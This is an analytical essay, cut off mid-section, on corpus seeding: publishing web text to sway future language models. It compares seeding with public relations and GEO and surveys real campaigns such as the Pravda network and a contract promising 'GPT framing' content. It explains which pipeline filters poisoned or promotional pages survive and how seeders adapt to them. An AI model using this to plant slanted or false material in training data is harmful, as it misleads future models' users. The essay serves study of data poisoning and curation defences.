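# When seeding text for AI training becomes indistinguishable from persuasion and public relations

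## Corpus seeding, public relations, and the argument that they converge

Corpus seeding means publishing text on the web to change the beliefs or behavior of future AI language models. The publisher, called a seeder, wants the text to enter a pretraining corpus, the large body of text, mostly from the web, from which a model first learns. Only the purpose matters to the definition, so a seeded page can be true or false, signed or anonymous, a careful essay or one of a thousand copies of a slogan.

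Propaganda researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for spreading false claims online so that they end up in the training data of large language models (LLMs) or are picked up by the search engines behind chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study of how chatbots answer questions about Russian disinformation, treats this as a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training material. Marketers use the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO) for writing or rewriting pages so that AI answer services are more likely to use and cite them.

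The older public relations term "earned media" means the coverage, links and attention that others give without payment. A charity earns media when it persuades a newspaper to report its findings, but not when it buys an advertisement. Whether anyone can distinguish seeding from the ordinary pursuit of earned media depends on how a web page gets into a corpus and what the corpus's builders know about the page.

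### How web text becomes a corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a foundation that copies a large sample of the public web roughly every month and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) explains that Common Crawl cannot fetch everything, so it chooses what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. A site that many others link to is therefore more likely to be copied at this first stage.

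*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open family of models, gives unusually full counts for the later stages. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Software first extracted the running text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed documents from blocklisted addresses, very short and very long documents, repetitive text, common spam phrases and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Exact copies made up 67 percent of these. After deleting them, along with near-copies and repeated passages, the institute had 9.7 billion documents. Other pipelines reduce their pools in much the same way. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

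The last stage was a quality filter. A filter is any rule or classifier that keeps or removes documents before training. This one was a small text classifier trained on answered questions and chat conversations as examples of good text, and on a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. The institute scored every document, sorted the pool into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers in each, and drew more heavily on the better tiers, so some pages entered the corpus more than once. Curation therefore determines how much a document counts as well as whether it is included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) adopts the same scheme, with a repeat rate that varies across 20 tiers.

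Web pages made up 76 percent of the final Olmo 3 training text. The 3.15 billion web documents kept were about one in eighty of those the institute started with. Much of the reduction came from removing repeat copies of the same pages, so a distinct page has a better chance of being included than that ratio suggests.

Training on a text adjusts the model's parameters, so the model can later repeat a claim without retrieving the page, often with no trace of where the claim came from. If a search tool instead fetches the page when a user asks a question, the model answers from that text and can name its source.

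OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search, and a site owner can allow one and block the other. The difference matters to seeders because source laundering, in which a model repeats a claim without its source, is mostly a risk with training. It benefits anyone whose name would weaken the message.

### What a curator can and cannot see

A curator is the person or team that decides which text enters a pretraining corpus and with what weight. According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), each capture is supplied as a raw page, a metadata file with the page's links, and plain text. The sample record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* has fields for the web address, the time of capture, and the server's address and technical responses, but none for a sponsor, a motive or an audience.

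| Property of a page | Where a curator can find it | Usual role in published pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Raw page or plain-text file | Main input to filters |
| Web address | Every record | Blocklists of spam and adult sites |
| Links | Metadata files and public link graphs | Steering the crawl |
| Crawl history | Dated captures and indexes of fetched addresses | Choosing among near-copies |
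| Who paid | Only where someone discloses it | None |
| Why the author wrote it | Nowhere, unless the author says so | None |
| How many people read it | With the site's owner, outside the crawl | None |

Of the properties visible to curators, links are the least used. Ostendorff reviewed the main published pipelines and found that they judge quality only from the text. The exceptions were blocklists and a few corpora that took their starting addresses from social platforms, which is at least a rough proxy for human attention. Common Crawl publishes a free graph of links between domains and suggests link-spam detection as one use. The release for May to July 2026 covers 118.0 million domains.

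Still, link counts are a poor guide to the quality of the text itself, at least as current classifiers score it. In Ostendorff's simulations, fetching the best-connected sites first produced between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as fetching sites at random. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each site would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Information about the site itself was more useful than its link count. About half of the variation in quality scores lay between sites, and a sample of three pages gave a useful forecast of the rest. This gives curators some basis for judging publishers as well as pages.

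Payment is harder to detect because it becomes visible only through disclosure, a statement on the page or in a public register of who paid for or directed a text. Even a disclosure on the page can get lost, because text extraction aims to drop headers and footers, where such notices often appear. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) also shows that four well-known pipelines (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) extract no page metadata, not even the publication date as a separate field. The archive's counts do not measure readership either. A guide to querying it, *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, warns that they record captures and "not popularity".

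These limits apply to the open pipelines. The largest commercial developers publish much less about how they choose text, and some may have traffic data or licensing records that open projects lack.

### The advice to write for AI

The best-known seeders, as defined above, are writers who publicly recommend seeding. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who stop publishing erase their facts, values and preferences from future models. In Gwern's view, much of the value of recent writing is "simply to get stuff into LLMs". Gwern would pay to have Gwern.net in training corpora, and already uploads heavily documented source code to make models more useful for Gwern's own work.

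The economist Tyler Cowen passed the advice on to his blog's readers in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). A few months later, in the Bloomberg Opinion column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) told anyone who writes, including people who post on social media, to count AI systems among their readers. His reasons include teaching the models, persuading them of a point of view, and gaining a kind of intellectual immortality. He advises making the writing free to read. Cowen has acted on the third reason himself. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025), he has written posts about his life between the ages of four and seven, which human readers might skip but a future AI biographer could use.

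*Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay in The American Scholar about these writers, quotes Gwern describing such work as "voting on the future of the shoggoth". A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the word is also a nickname for large AI models. Comparing the work to voting presents influence over models as something that anyone may legitimately seek.

Other writers doubt that corpus seeding works. In *Writing For The AIs*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the example of an essay in favour of atheism. He argues that if a model averages over everything people have written on religion, one essay will have almost no effect, and whoever publishes thousands of texts will have more influence. If the model reasons for itself, a sufficiently capable one will soon not need the essay. He adds that developers' later training will probably determine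 how a model handles religion. The software engineer Goedecke also writes partly to be represented in training data, but agrees with Alexander that trying to shape a model's personality is pointless, and hopes only that models will pass ideas on to other people.

Few people would call any of this an attack, whatever its effect, because it is signed, it competes for human readers, and the writers say openly what they are doing. Cowen identifies AIs as readers in the first sentence of his column and ends with a question addressed to them. But a columnist could write about trade or schools with the same readers in mind and never mention them, and the text might not show that it was also meant for machines.

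Commercial advice has moved in the same direction. Prowly, which sells public relations software, defines "LLM seeding" as getting content into both the datasets and the lookup sources that models rely on. It advertises largely traditional tactics, such as coverage in established outlets, expert comment for journalists and customer reviews. Its guide is good evidence of what the trade now sells, but does little to establish that the tactics change models. Common Crawl has also published guidance for site owners on staying in the crawl. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) recommends sourced, rule-abiding Wikipedia editing to animal welfare groups as a cheap way to influence AI.

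### The convergence argument

According to the convergence argument, a seeder who writes original text and earns links and readers does what an advocate does, so no filter can remove the text of one and keep the text of the other. The comparison is with honest persuasion, in which advocates say who they are, do not deceive, and compete for the attention of people who can answer back. The argument has four steps, and different evidence would count against each.

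1. **Filters act on observable marks.** A filter can use the text, the address, the links and the crawl history, and it cannot use a purpose that leaves no trace in them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that pages with simulated planted comments survived a standard set of filters at a rate of 5.5 percent, close to the 7.2 percent for pages with natural comments. The step would fail if curators could obtain what the crawl lacks, such as payment records or audience figures, for a large share of the web. It would also weaken if purpose did leave a trace, for instance if a classifier could pick out seeded essays from their wording on subjects and authors it had never met.

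2. **A seeder can truly earn those marks.** Nothing stops a seeder from hiring good writers, doing original research and winning links from people who find the work useful. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026), a paper on manipulated web pages, builds a stronger version into its threat model, where pages made to influence future models are "indistinguishable from high-quality data to standard filters". That is an assumption, and the convergence argument needs real cases. Contrary evidence would be a record of campaigns that tried to win links and readers and could not, or that managed it only on a scale too small to affect a model. It would matter, too, if most seeders fake their marks. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study by Castillo and colleagues in which patterns of links exposed web spam better than text alone, so faked popularity may be easier to catch than the real thing.

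3. **A filter that removes such a seeder also removes advocates with the same marks.** Let *x* stand for everything the filter observes about a document and *f*(*x*) for the probability that it removes the document. If a seeded page and an advocate's page share the same *x*, they face the same *f*(*x*), however clever the filter. Usually the marks will overlap only in part. In that case the share of seeded pages that a filter removes can exceed the share of advocates' pages that it removes by at most the total variation distance between the two groups, a number that is 0 when their marks have the same distribution and 1 when they have none in common. How near the number is to 0 is a question of fact. A fair test would match seeded and honest pages on links, readership and originality, then run a filter over both. High removal of the seeded pages with few false positives, meaning honest documents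 that the filter removes as seeding, would refute the step.

4. **The achievable aim is therefore a higher cost of seeding, not the absence of influence.** If developers cannot remove every seeder without silencing advocates, they can still make the cheap methods fail, until seeding costs about as much as honest persuasion. Two kinds of evidence would undercut this conclusion. One is that cost does not bind, because AI writes original text for almost nothing or because the seeders who matter most have government budgets. The other is that developers can cancel the influence after the text is in the corpus, as Alexander expects later training to do for religion, in which case they need neither a perfect filter nor a higher price.

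## How filters push seeders towards ordinary publishing

Seeders have little reason to earn links and readers while easier methods work. The convergence argument therefore holds only if curators block those methods and seeders respond by publishing better pages instead of finding a new trick. Both have partly happened in web search, but there is less evidence of either in AI training data.

### Copies, links and prose

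The crudest form of seeding is to post one text on a thousand pages, but duplicate removal eliminates most of its value. It also catches near-copies, so swapping a few synonyms helps little. The seeder therefore has to pay writers for a thousand texts that make the same point in different words, or generate them with a language model and pay an editor to check them. Public relations agencies do much the same when they pitch one story to a trade magazine and a local newspaper with a different angle for each.

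Seeders still copy text where nobody penalises copying. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a network of accounts on three Chinese content platforms. The network publishes promotional articles for paying clients so that AI assistants will find the articles when they search the web. Of the articles whose titles the researchers compared, 14 percent had a near-identical title on another account. One template, a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Matching titles do not prove that the articles match, but most of the assistants in the study reached the network through copies on other sites, so repetition still works in that market.

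Another problem with putting a thousand different texts on unknown sites is that the crawler may never fetch them. Common Crawl favours well-connected sites, so the seeder needs links. The seeder can fake these cheaply by buying links or building a ring of sites that link to each other. If someone then checks for unnatural patterns of links, the seeder has to persuade strangers to link voluntarily. That means paying for something worth linking to, such as a survey or a useful free tool, and for staff who tell journalists about it. Links won this way are ordinary earned media. The pressure to earn them is still weak in the open pipelines, which hardly use links after the crawl.

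Quality classifiers score the text itself, and they give low scores to slogans and strings of keywords. The seeder therefore hires a competent writer to produce a clearly structured text with references, as a think tank does when it commissions a policy paper. The strength of this effect depends on the examples of good text used to train the classifier. Olmo 3's classifier was trained on question-and-answer examples, which should favour clear explanation. Such a classifier does not look up sources, so a false reference may score as well as a real one, and the seeder has more reason to improve the style than the accuracy.

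One audit suggests that news-like writing from doubtful sites can do well under such scoring. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip maker Nvidia, for pages from 306 domains associated with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites. The high-quality part of the corpus held 30 such documents per million, and the low-quality part held only 2. But the search matched only domains, and Brandizzi judged just 2.68 percent or so of the documents matched in the wider web archive to be hardcore propaganda. Those matches go back to 2013, and about two thirds were in Ukrainian or Slovak, languages in which long-established newspapers also use the name Pravda. Some of the matched pages may therefore be ordinary journalism that the classifier correctly rated as high quality.

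### When earning readers is the best reply

Whether a filter leads seeders to honest work or to better fakes depends on what each costs. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give a model of this choice. An agent has a budget *B* of effort and divides it among activities, spending *e*ⱼ on activity *j*. The evaluator cannot see the effort. It sees only features, and each feature *i* takes the value

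*F*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ *e*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼᵢ is the amount that a unit of activity *j* adds to feature *i*, and *g*ᵢ is an increasing function that allows for diminishing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent spends the budget in whatever way scores highest. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are a student who can study or cheat, and a restaurant that can improve its food or pay for reviews.

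Suppose a seeder has 10 units of effort and a curator looks at two features, links and discussion. Discussion means pages elsewhere that quote or answer the text, which a curator could in principle find in the crawl. A unit spent on faking either feature adds 3 to that feature alone. A unit spent on earning readers adds only 2 to each, but it raises both, because some readers link to the page and some write about it. The example leaves out diminishing returns for simplicity.

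| Where the 10 units go | Links | Discussion | Score if only links count | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faking links | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Faking discussion | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Half on each kind of faking | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Earning readers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The seeder does best by faking links if only links count, but by earning readers if the curator adds links and discussion together, even though faking is the more efficient way to raise either one alone. If the curator instead gives links a share *w* of the weight and discussion the rest, earning readers scores 20, faking links scores 30*w* and faking discussion scores 30(1 − *w*), so earning readers scores highest for any *w* between one third and two thirds.

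Choosing the weights well stops working once faking is easy enough. To match one unit of effort spent earning readers, a faker needs 2/3 of a unit for links and 2/3 for discussion, or 4/3 units in all, so faking both takes more effort than earning readers. If faking becomes easier, so that a unit of effort yields 5 instead of 3, the faker needs only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 units to match the honest seeder on both features, and has effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that once this sum falls below 1, no rule that rewards higher features can make the honest activity worthwhile. If the sum is 1 or more, some weighted sum of the features can, however much effort the seeder has available.

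This matters for seeding because language models make discussion easier to fake and probably do less to make real readers easier to win. A curator could respond by adding features. If readers also raise a third feature by 2 per unit and fakers can raise it by 5, the sum goes back up to 1.2. This defence fails if one kind of fake raises several features at once, as a network of automated accounts that both link and comment might.

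Keeping the rule secret is a weaker defence. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that people can infer a rule by watching its decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders. Seeders can observe less about pretraining than about search, because a page's search rank is visible within days, while commercial developers rarely reveal whether they kept a page. But seeders can read published recipes and check open corpora for their pages.

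The model also leaves the evaluator to decide which kinds of effort are desirable. In the example, the curator wants seeders to earn readers, and they do, but they have no incentive in the model to tell those readers who is paying.

### Knowing what causes quality

In the table, the curator knows which activities are honest and how each one affects the features. In practice, a curator mostly has correlations. Good pages tend to cite sources, for example, and there are two possible reasons. Looking up sources may make a writer more accurate, in which case a filter that favours citations will lead seeders to write more accurate pages. Or careful writers may just be more likely to cite, in which case seeders will add citations without making their pages more accurate. A crawl could show the same correlation in both cases.

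Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define the difference between improvement and gaming in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. A rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average level of the quality the evaluator cares about. Otherwise it encourages gaming. They prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out cause and effect. Suppose a method always finds an improving rule when one exists. One could take any two directly related variables, make it possible to change only the first, and use the method to look for a rule that improves the second. The method will find one if the first variable causes the second and fail if the causation runs the other way. Observational data alone cannot generally settle the direction of causation, so no method that uses only such data can always design good incentives.

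Miller and colleagues say these "are not hardness results per se", since experiments can reveal causes. A curator could favour citations in one subject, leave another alone, and later compare the accuracy of new pages in both. But the test would work only if authors knew about the change and had time to respond, which could take years.

In their framework, a rule that rewards a mere symptom of quality can still produce improvement, provided that the easiest way to change the symptom is to change its cause. Links may work like this. They do not make a page good, but if they are hard enough to fake, doing good work becomes the easiest way to get them.

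*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about how strict a rule should be. In its model, the designer sets a threshold first, and people then choose to manipulate their score, improve, or do nothing. Improvement is harder than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. A designer who anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold than one who does not, and more people choose to improve. Some well-qualified people still manipulate, because they fall just short of the threshold and manipulation is the easier way over it. The web has plenty of similar cases, such as good small publishers who also buy a few links. The numerical tests used data built from credit scores, so how strict a text filter should be is an open question.

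The convergence argument depends most on the choice of *Y*. If *Y* is the quality of the text, a seeder who writes an excellent article has improved, and the curator has no reason to object. If *Y* is openness about who paid, rewarding links, style and originality will not produce it, because they do not cause it. The usual filters could fully meet their own standard and still leave a corpus full of well-written seeding.

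### What happened in web search

Search engines and website owners have had this exchange for more than two decades. Google's early rankings relied heavily on links, so people bought and manufactured them. Google's current spam policy defines link spam as creating links "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Its examples include paying for links, swapping goods for them, and distributing press releases that contain links with optimized wording. A separate rule covers mass-producing pages with "little to no value to users, no matter how it's created". Google (2024) announced that rule in March 2024, along with rules against buying expired domains for their reputation and placing pages on a respected site to benefit from its ranking.

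Both definitions depend on purpose, which a search engine cannot detect any better than a curator can. Google therefore lists conduct that it can observe and sends some cases to human reviewers. To judge whether a third party's page belongs on its host site, for example, the reviewers consider how the page looks, who takes responsibility for it and whether copies appear elsewhere. Under the policy, none of these factors is necessary or sufficient.

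Google's staff say its filters have mainly made faked links worthless. Google's *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) says two decades of work have greatly reduced the effectiveness of link spam, but admits that some sites still build spammy links on purpose. In its search office hours, Google (2022) explained that its systems detect unnatural links and cancel their effect, so people who spend money on links "truly have no way of knowing" whether it was worth it. John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, said that "most of those links do nothing", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2023). In the effort model, Google mainly reduced what a unit of faking produces, rather than changing the weight on links. Google is describing its own success in these statements and gives no figures.

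Part of the trade moved to what marketers call content marketing and "digital PR". A writer for Search Engine Journal (2021) summed up digital PR as "Create something worth linking to and tell others about it." The same article quotes Mueller as saying "I love some of the things I see from digital pr". He thought it a shame that people lumped it in with spammy link building, and said it was probably more important than technical work on a site in many cases. Days earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2021), he had told a questioner that paying for blog reviews or PR news articles to get links that count towards ranking broke the guidelines. Google thus approved of coverage that a firm earns but not coverage that it buys, though a firm can also pay an agency to earn coverage. Jono Alderson, then at the search software company Yoast, objected for that reason, saying that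 a search engine should return the best results and not reward whoever paid an agency the most. Others expected link builders simply to rename themselves.

Search engines do less well in independent measurements. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google (through a privacy service), Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages had, on average, more affiliate links, which pay the site a commission on sales, and more repetitive wording. Ranking updates helped only temporarily. The researchers also sorted the most prominent sites by hand into classes such as magazines, content farms and spam, and two of them agreed on about three quarters of the sites. Seven of their disagreements were between magazine and content farm, and five between content farm and spam. They concluded that the line between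 harmless content and spam was becoming "increasingly blurry". This supports the convergence argument in one respect, since even people looking closely could not always tell harmless content from spam. But it also shows convergence in the wrong direction, with respectable publishers becoming more like content farms.

AI answers have since removed one reason to win human readers. In an interview transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Robby Stein On SEO For AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025), Stein, a vice president for Google Search, said that public articles and lists of top businesses help Google's AI find a firm. The interviewer replied that her friends never saw the press coverage she paid for but AI did, so she was now investing in PR "not for people to see it, but for AI". Stein called that "a good way of thinking about it" and then recommended clear and helpful content. PPC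 Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google made explicit that its spam policies also apply to AI responses.

The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied is close to the extreme case of PR without readers. Its accounts present themselves as news outlets or experts, yet the median account on Bilibili, the main platform in the study, has 9 followers. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast exposed the trade, using ranked lists as its example. Among articles on the network's core Bilibili accounts, the share with titles promising a ranking fell from 50 percent in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while the share with titles posing a buyer's question rose from 14 to 22 percent. A campaign for one bicycle brand kept its rankings until September and then changed within days. Many of its new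 articles warned that rankings and AI answers mislead buyers, then gave the brand's "real" standing. The researchers cannot rule out that clients had started to order a different kind of article. Still, the network changed its wording without gaining an audience, as the effort model predicts when an evaluator does not reward having readers.

### What got through to a trained model

The most direct evidence about pretraining comes from *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026. The lab searched Common Crawl for sites that researchers had already tied to influence operations. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a full directory of its pages, which helps crawlers find them, and DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software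 had probably also come to rate the domain more highly. The total is tiny compared with even one monthly crawl, but it could have more influence on narrow topics that few others write about.

The lab then tested whether such material had reached Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has not been further trained to act as a chat assistant. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

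| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, as most pages postdate the model |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No article reproduced |
| Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Many pages, but empty shells in the sample checked | No article reproduced |
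| Article on Ukrainian "biolabs" by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost verbatim |
| Press release by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, on PR Newswire | Archived as readable text | Reproduced almost verbatim |

The test found no trace of the covert news sites, but it did find traces of an ordinary press release. CGTN had issued the release openly to promote a documentary about the Iraq War, through a commercial newswire like those that companies and charities use every day. Even Google's rule against borrowing a respected site's rank exempts press release services. A seeder who learned from this would hire a PR firm instead of running a fake newspaper.

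The results fit the convergence argument, but they are weak evidence for it. The Glassbridge sites failed because their pages load text with scripts that Common Crawl's software does not run, so no quality filter was involved. The Doppelgänger result is ambiguous. DFRLab correctly concludes that archiving does not guarantee that a model learns a text, but a model can also train on a page without being able to recite it. Models recite best what they have seen many times, and newswire releases tend to appear on many sites. The press release may have got through because it was widely copied rather than because it came through a respectable channel. If so, removing duplicates would have been the remedy.

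DFRLab acknowledges other limits. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, well behind current systems. A text's presence in Common Crawl does not prove that it was in Meta's training data, because Meta applies its own filters and outsiders cannot reconstruct that data. A model may also recite a press release without treating its claims as true. The test shows that a text affected the model, but doesn't measure whether the model's answers on Iraq or Ukraine changed.

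### Adapting to a signal without getting better

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, August 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the web would gain better pages if seeders moved towards ordinary publishing. It simulates how an AI system ranks documents, and no model in it trains on the results, but it shows what can happen when many authors keep adapting to the same signal.

The experiment used documents from six domains (retail, video games, books, web, news and debate), with 20 queries in each and 5 to 10 documents per query. In each of 20 rounds, one language model ranked the documents. A simple statistical model then compared the top 10 percent with the rest on 25 features, such as length, readability and citation density, and picked the five that best separated the two groups. A second language model rewrote about 29 percent of the lower-ranked documents to bring them closer to the top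 10 percent on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. A third language model, from a different developer, scored quality.

The correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. The drop was smallest in books (0.018) and largest in web (0.107). The drops are small, but the correlation was weak to begin with. In news, for example, it fell from 0.164 to 0.060.

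Rewriting alone does not seem to explain the fall in correlation. When the researchers replaced the winners' features with random targets, the correlation barely moved in retail and debate and fell by 0.036 in news, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment. In a second control, nobody rewrote the documents, and they stayed as similar to one another as before. Looking like a winner became a less reliable sign of quality even though the pages did not get worse. Their quality scores hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail.

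Miller and colleagues describe this problem. The simulated authors copied whatever correlated with success, without knowing what caused quality, and the ranker never changed its criteria in response. A curator who retrains a quality classifier for each new corpus might do better. Seeders would also learn more slowly than the simulated authors, who got clear feedback after every round.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the idea that quality scoring makes seeders cite their sources. In some domains, several of the features that measure evidence, a group that includes citations, statistics and named sources, were associated with a lower rank after controlling for the other features. Gao and colleagues warn that this is only an association, but an author who copied the winners in those domains would have had reason to offer less evidence.

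## Recent campaigns compared on links, readers, original writing and disclosure

Simulated authors show how seeders might adapt, but the convergence argument is about real authors. We can compare recent campaigns by asking whether other people linked to them voluntarily, whether people read them, whether the writing was original, whether they named their sponsors, and whether what they published was accurate.

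### Who paid, and for what

The clearest statement of intent is in a contract from August 2025, in which Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, agreed to produce media for the Israeli government through the advertising group Havas. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, reported that the contract was worth $6 million and promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". That means the firm would publish pages to change how chatbots such as ChatGPT present a subject. The firm also had to aim at least 80 percent of its content at young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and reach 50 million impressions a month.

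The sum has since grown. Poulson found a December filing for $9 million, reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. A schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in June lists seven monthly items of $4.5 million each from April to October 2026, a total of $31.5 million. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which reprints the opening of an investigation by Drop Site News, puts the whole contract at $46.5 million. But every item in the June schedule is labeled "Digital Advertising", so the websites meant for AI models may account for only a small part of the money.

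Havas also hired Piro, a New York media company, for the same government. The work order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) sets aside $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. The Jerusalem Post found another order, dated July 2026, for $100,000 of "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content". Piro runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that publishes reports on Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. The filings do not show how much of the $1 million went to the institute.

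Piro's agreement does not mention AI models, but the firm sells companies a form of GEO that it calls AI Story Optimization. According to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Piro offers to map the discussion threads, reviews, video transcripts and publishers' pages that models draw on, and to score each by its effect on models' answers about the client. It then looks for places where the client's story is thin or inconsistent and strengthens them. Public relations firms have always done something similar with newspapers. Piro says its audiences are both the model that recommends a brand and the person who believes the recommendation.

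Other seeders announce their purpose without being asked. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) and Sentient Futures, two groups that want AI systems to care about animals, run a website that turns anyone's idea into a machine-written essay or story. In these texts, AI systems protect animals or digital minds. The groups offered $5,000 in prizes for the best pieces and plan to give the collection directly to AI developers. Aaron Silverbook's project is to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. Despite his doubts about seeding, Scott Alexander gave the project $5,000 for computing through his grants programme in 2025.

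Researchers have had to infer the Pravda network's intent because no contract is public. The case that the network aims at AI models rests mainly on the volume of its output and on chatbots' answers.

Two more campaigns are useful for comparison because each tries to pass for ordinary publishing, though neither has a documented interest in AI models. The International Burke Institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI calls it the core of a Russian influence operation and in August 2026 banned ChatGPT accounts that had produced social media posts promoting it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). The institute says that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its publications does not prove coordination or funding.

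The other is a group of seven news sites that publish in languages from Arabic to Korean. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) linked them to General Dynamics Information Technology, a contractor that once ran news sites for the US military. The contractor buys Google advertising for all seven, and four of them share a tracking code with an older site that named the military's Central Command as its sponsor. DiResta says the advertising does not prove who directs or edits the sites.

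### Links and readers

Press reports on these campaigns rarely count links. DFRLab believes that Common Crawl had come to rate the English-language Pravda site more highly, which suggests that the site gained links, but not that people unconnected to it gave them freely. The Burke Institute got a small amount of earned media through a few people who represented it in interviews and at conferences. The Hanover Institute was covered by several newspapers and magazines within weeks, but nearly all of the coverage was about the campaign itself. If those articles link to the site, they may still help it, because measures such as harmonic centrality count links from critics and admirers equally.

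The Pentagon-linked sites had by far the largest audience, but they seem to have paid for it through promotion. Posts from their main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. Over 56 million of these went to 227 Spanish-language posts from Entorno Diario, a site for Latin America, or about 250,000 views per post. The site's English account published similar material and averaged 18 views per post. Views of the Spanish posts fell to almost nothing whenever the apparent promotion stopped. DiResta found only a few dozen outside accounts that shared links to the seven sites, far too few to explain the views.

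Real people saw the posts, however, and some of them responded. On Entorno Diario's posts, 24 users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, to check claims about 31 times. One wrote four posts challenging an article that blamed deforestation in Bolivia on Chinese demand. This is closer to honest persuasion than a network of automated accounts would be, since the audience could and did object. But the reactions were not earned media in the sense a curator would want, because someone paid to show the posts to people who had not chosen them.

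Clock Tower X has attracted fewer readers for its money. Most of its sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site News. Poulson found that the most popular video on its main YouTube channel had about 8,900 views, and that the video on the front page of Allyvia, a site about the benefits of the US–Israeli alliance, had 364. The contract's target of 50 million impressions is a poor measure of readership, since an impression can be an advertisement that someone scrolled past.

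The Burke Institute did somewhat better. OpenAI reported few views for posts from individual accounts and few subscribers to the institute's official accounts, but the operation's Telegram channels each had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Follower counts do not measure how many people read the posts.

No readership figures are public for the Hanover Institute, but its pace makes a large loyal audience unlikely. The Guardian counted more than 560,000 words published between 6 and 14 August, according to Wullman (2026) in *124 reports in nine days*. At 240 words a minute, a subscriber would have needed over four hours a day to keep up. The 5,000 novels would take far longer to read, so a loyal audience for them is even less likely. Readers hardly matter for the animal-welfare collection, because its sponsors plan to give it to developers and don't need a crawler to find it.

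### Original writing

OpenAI examined 36 articles on the Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were real academic articles credited to the wrong authors. The site credited one article on migration, from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, to a professor of food science in Melbourne. It corrected that name after OpenAI's report. The Pravda sites mostly republish items from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Removing duplicates from training data should catch much of this material.

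DiResta recovered 553 pages from Entorno Diario. About a third were wire stories from Agence France-Presse, which many newspapers also print, and just over half carried the names of individual journalists. Across the seven sites, DiResta listed 55 such names and could not verify 31 of them. Some of the others were established reporters, so the network pays for original journalism, as a think tank or a trade magazine might.

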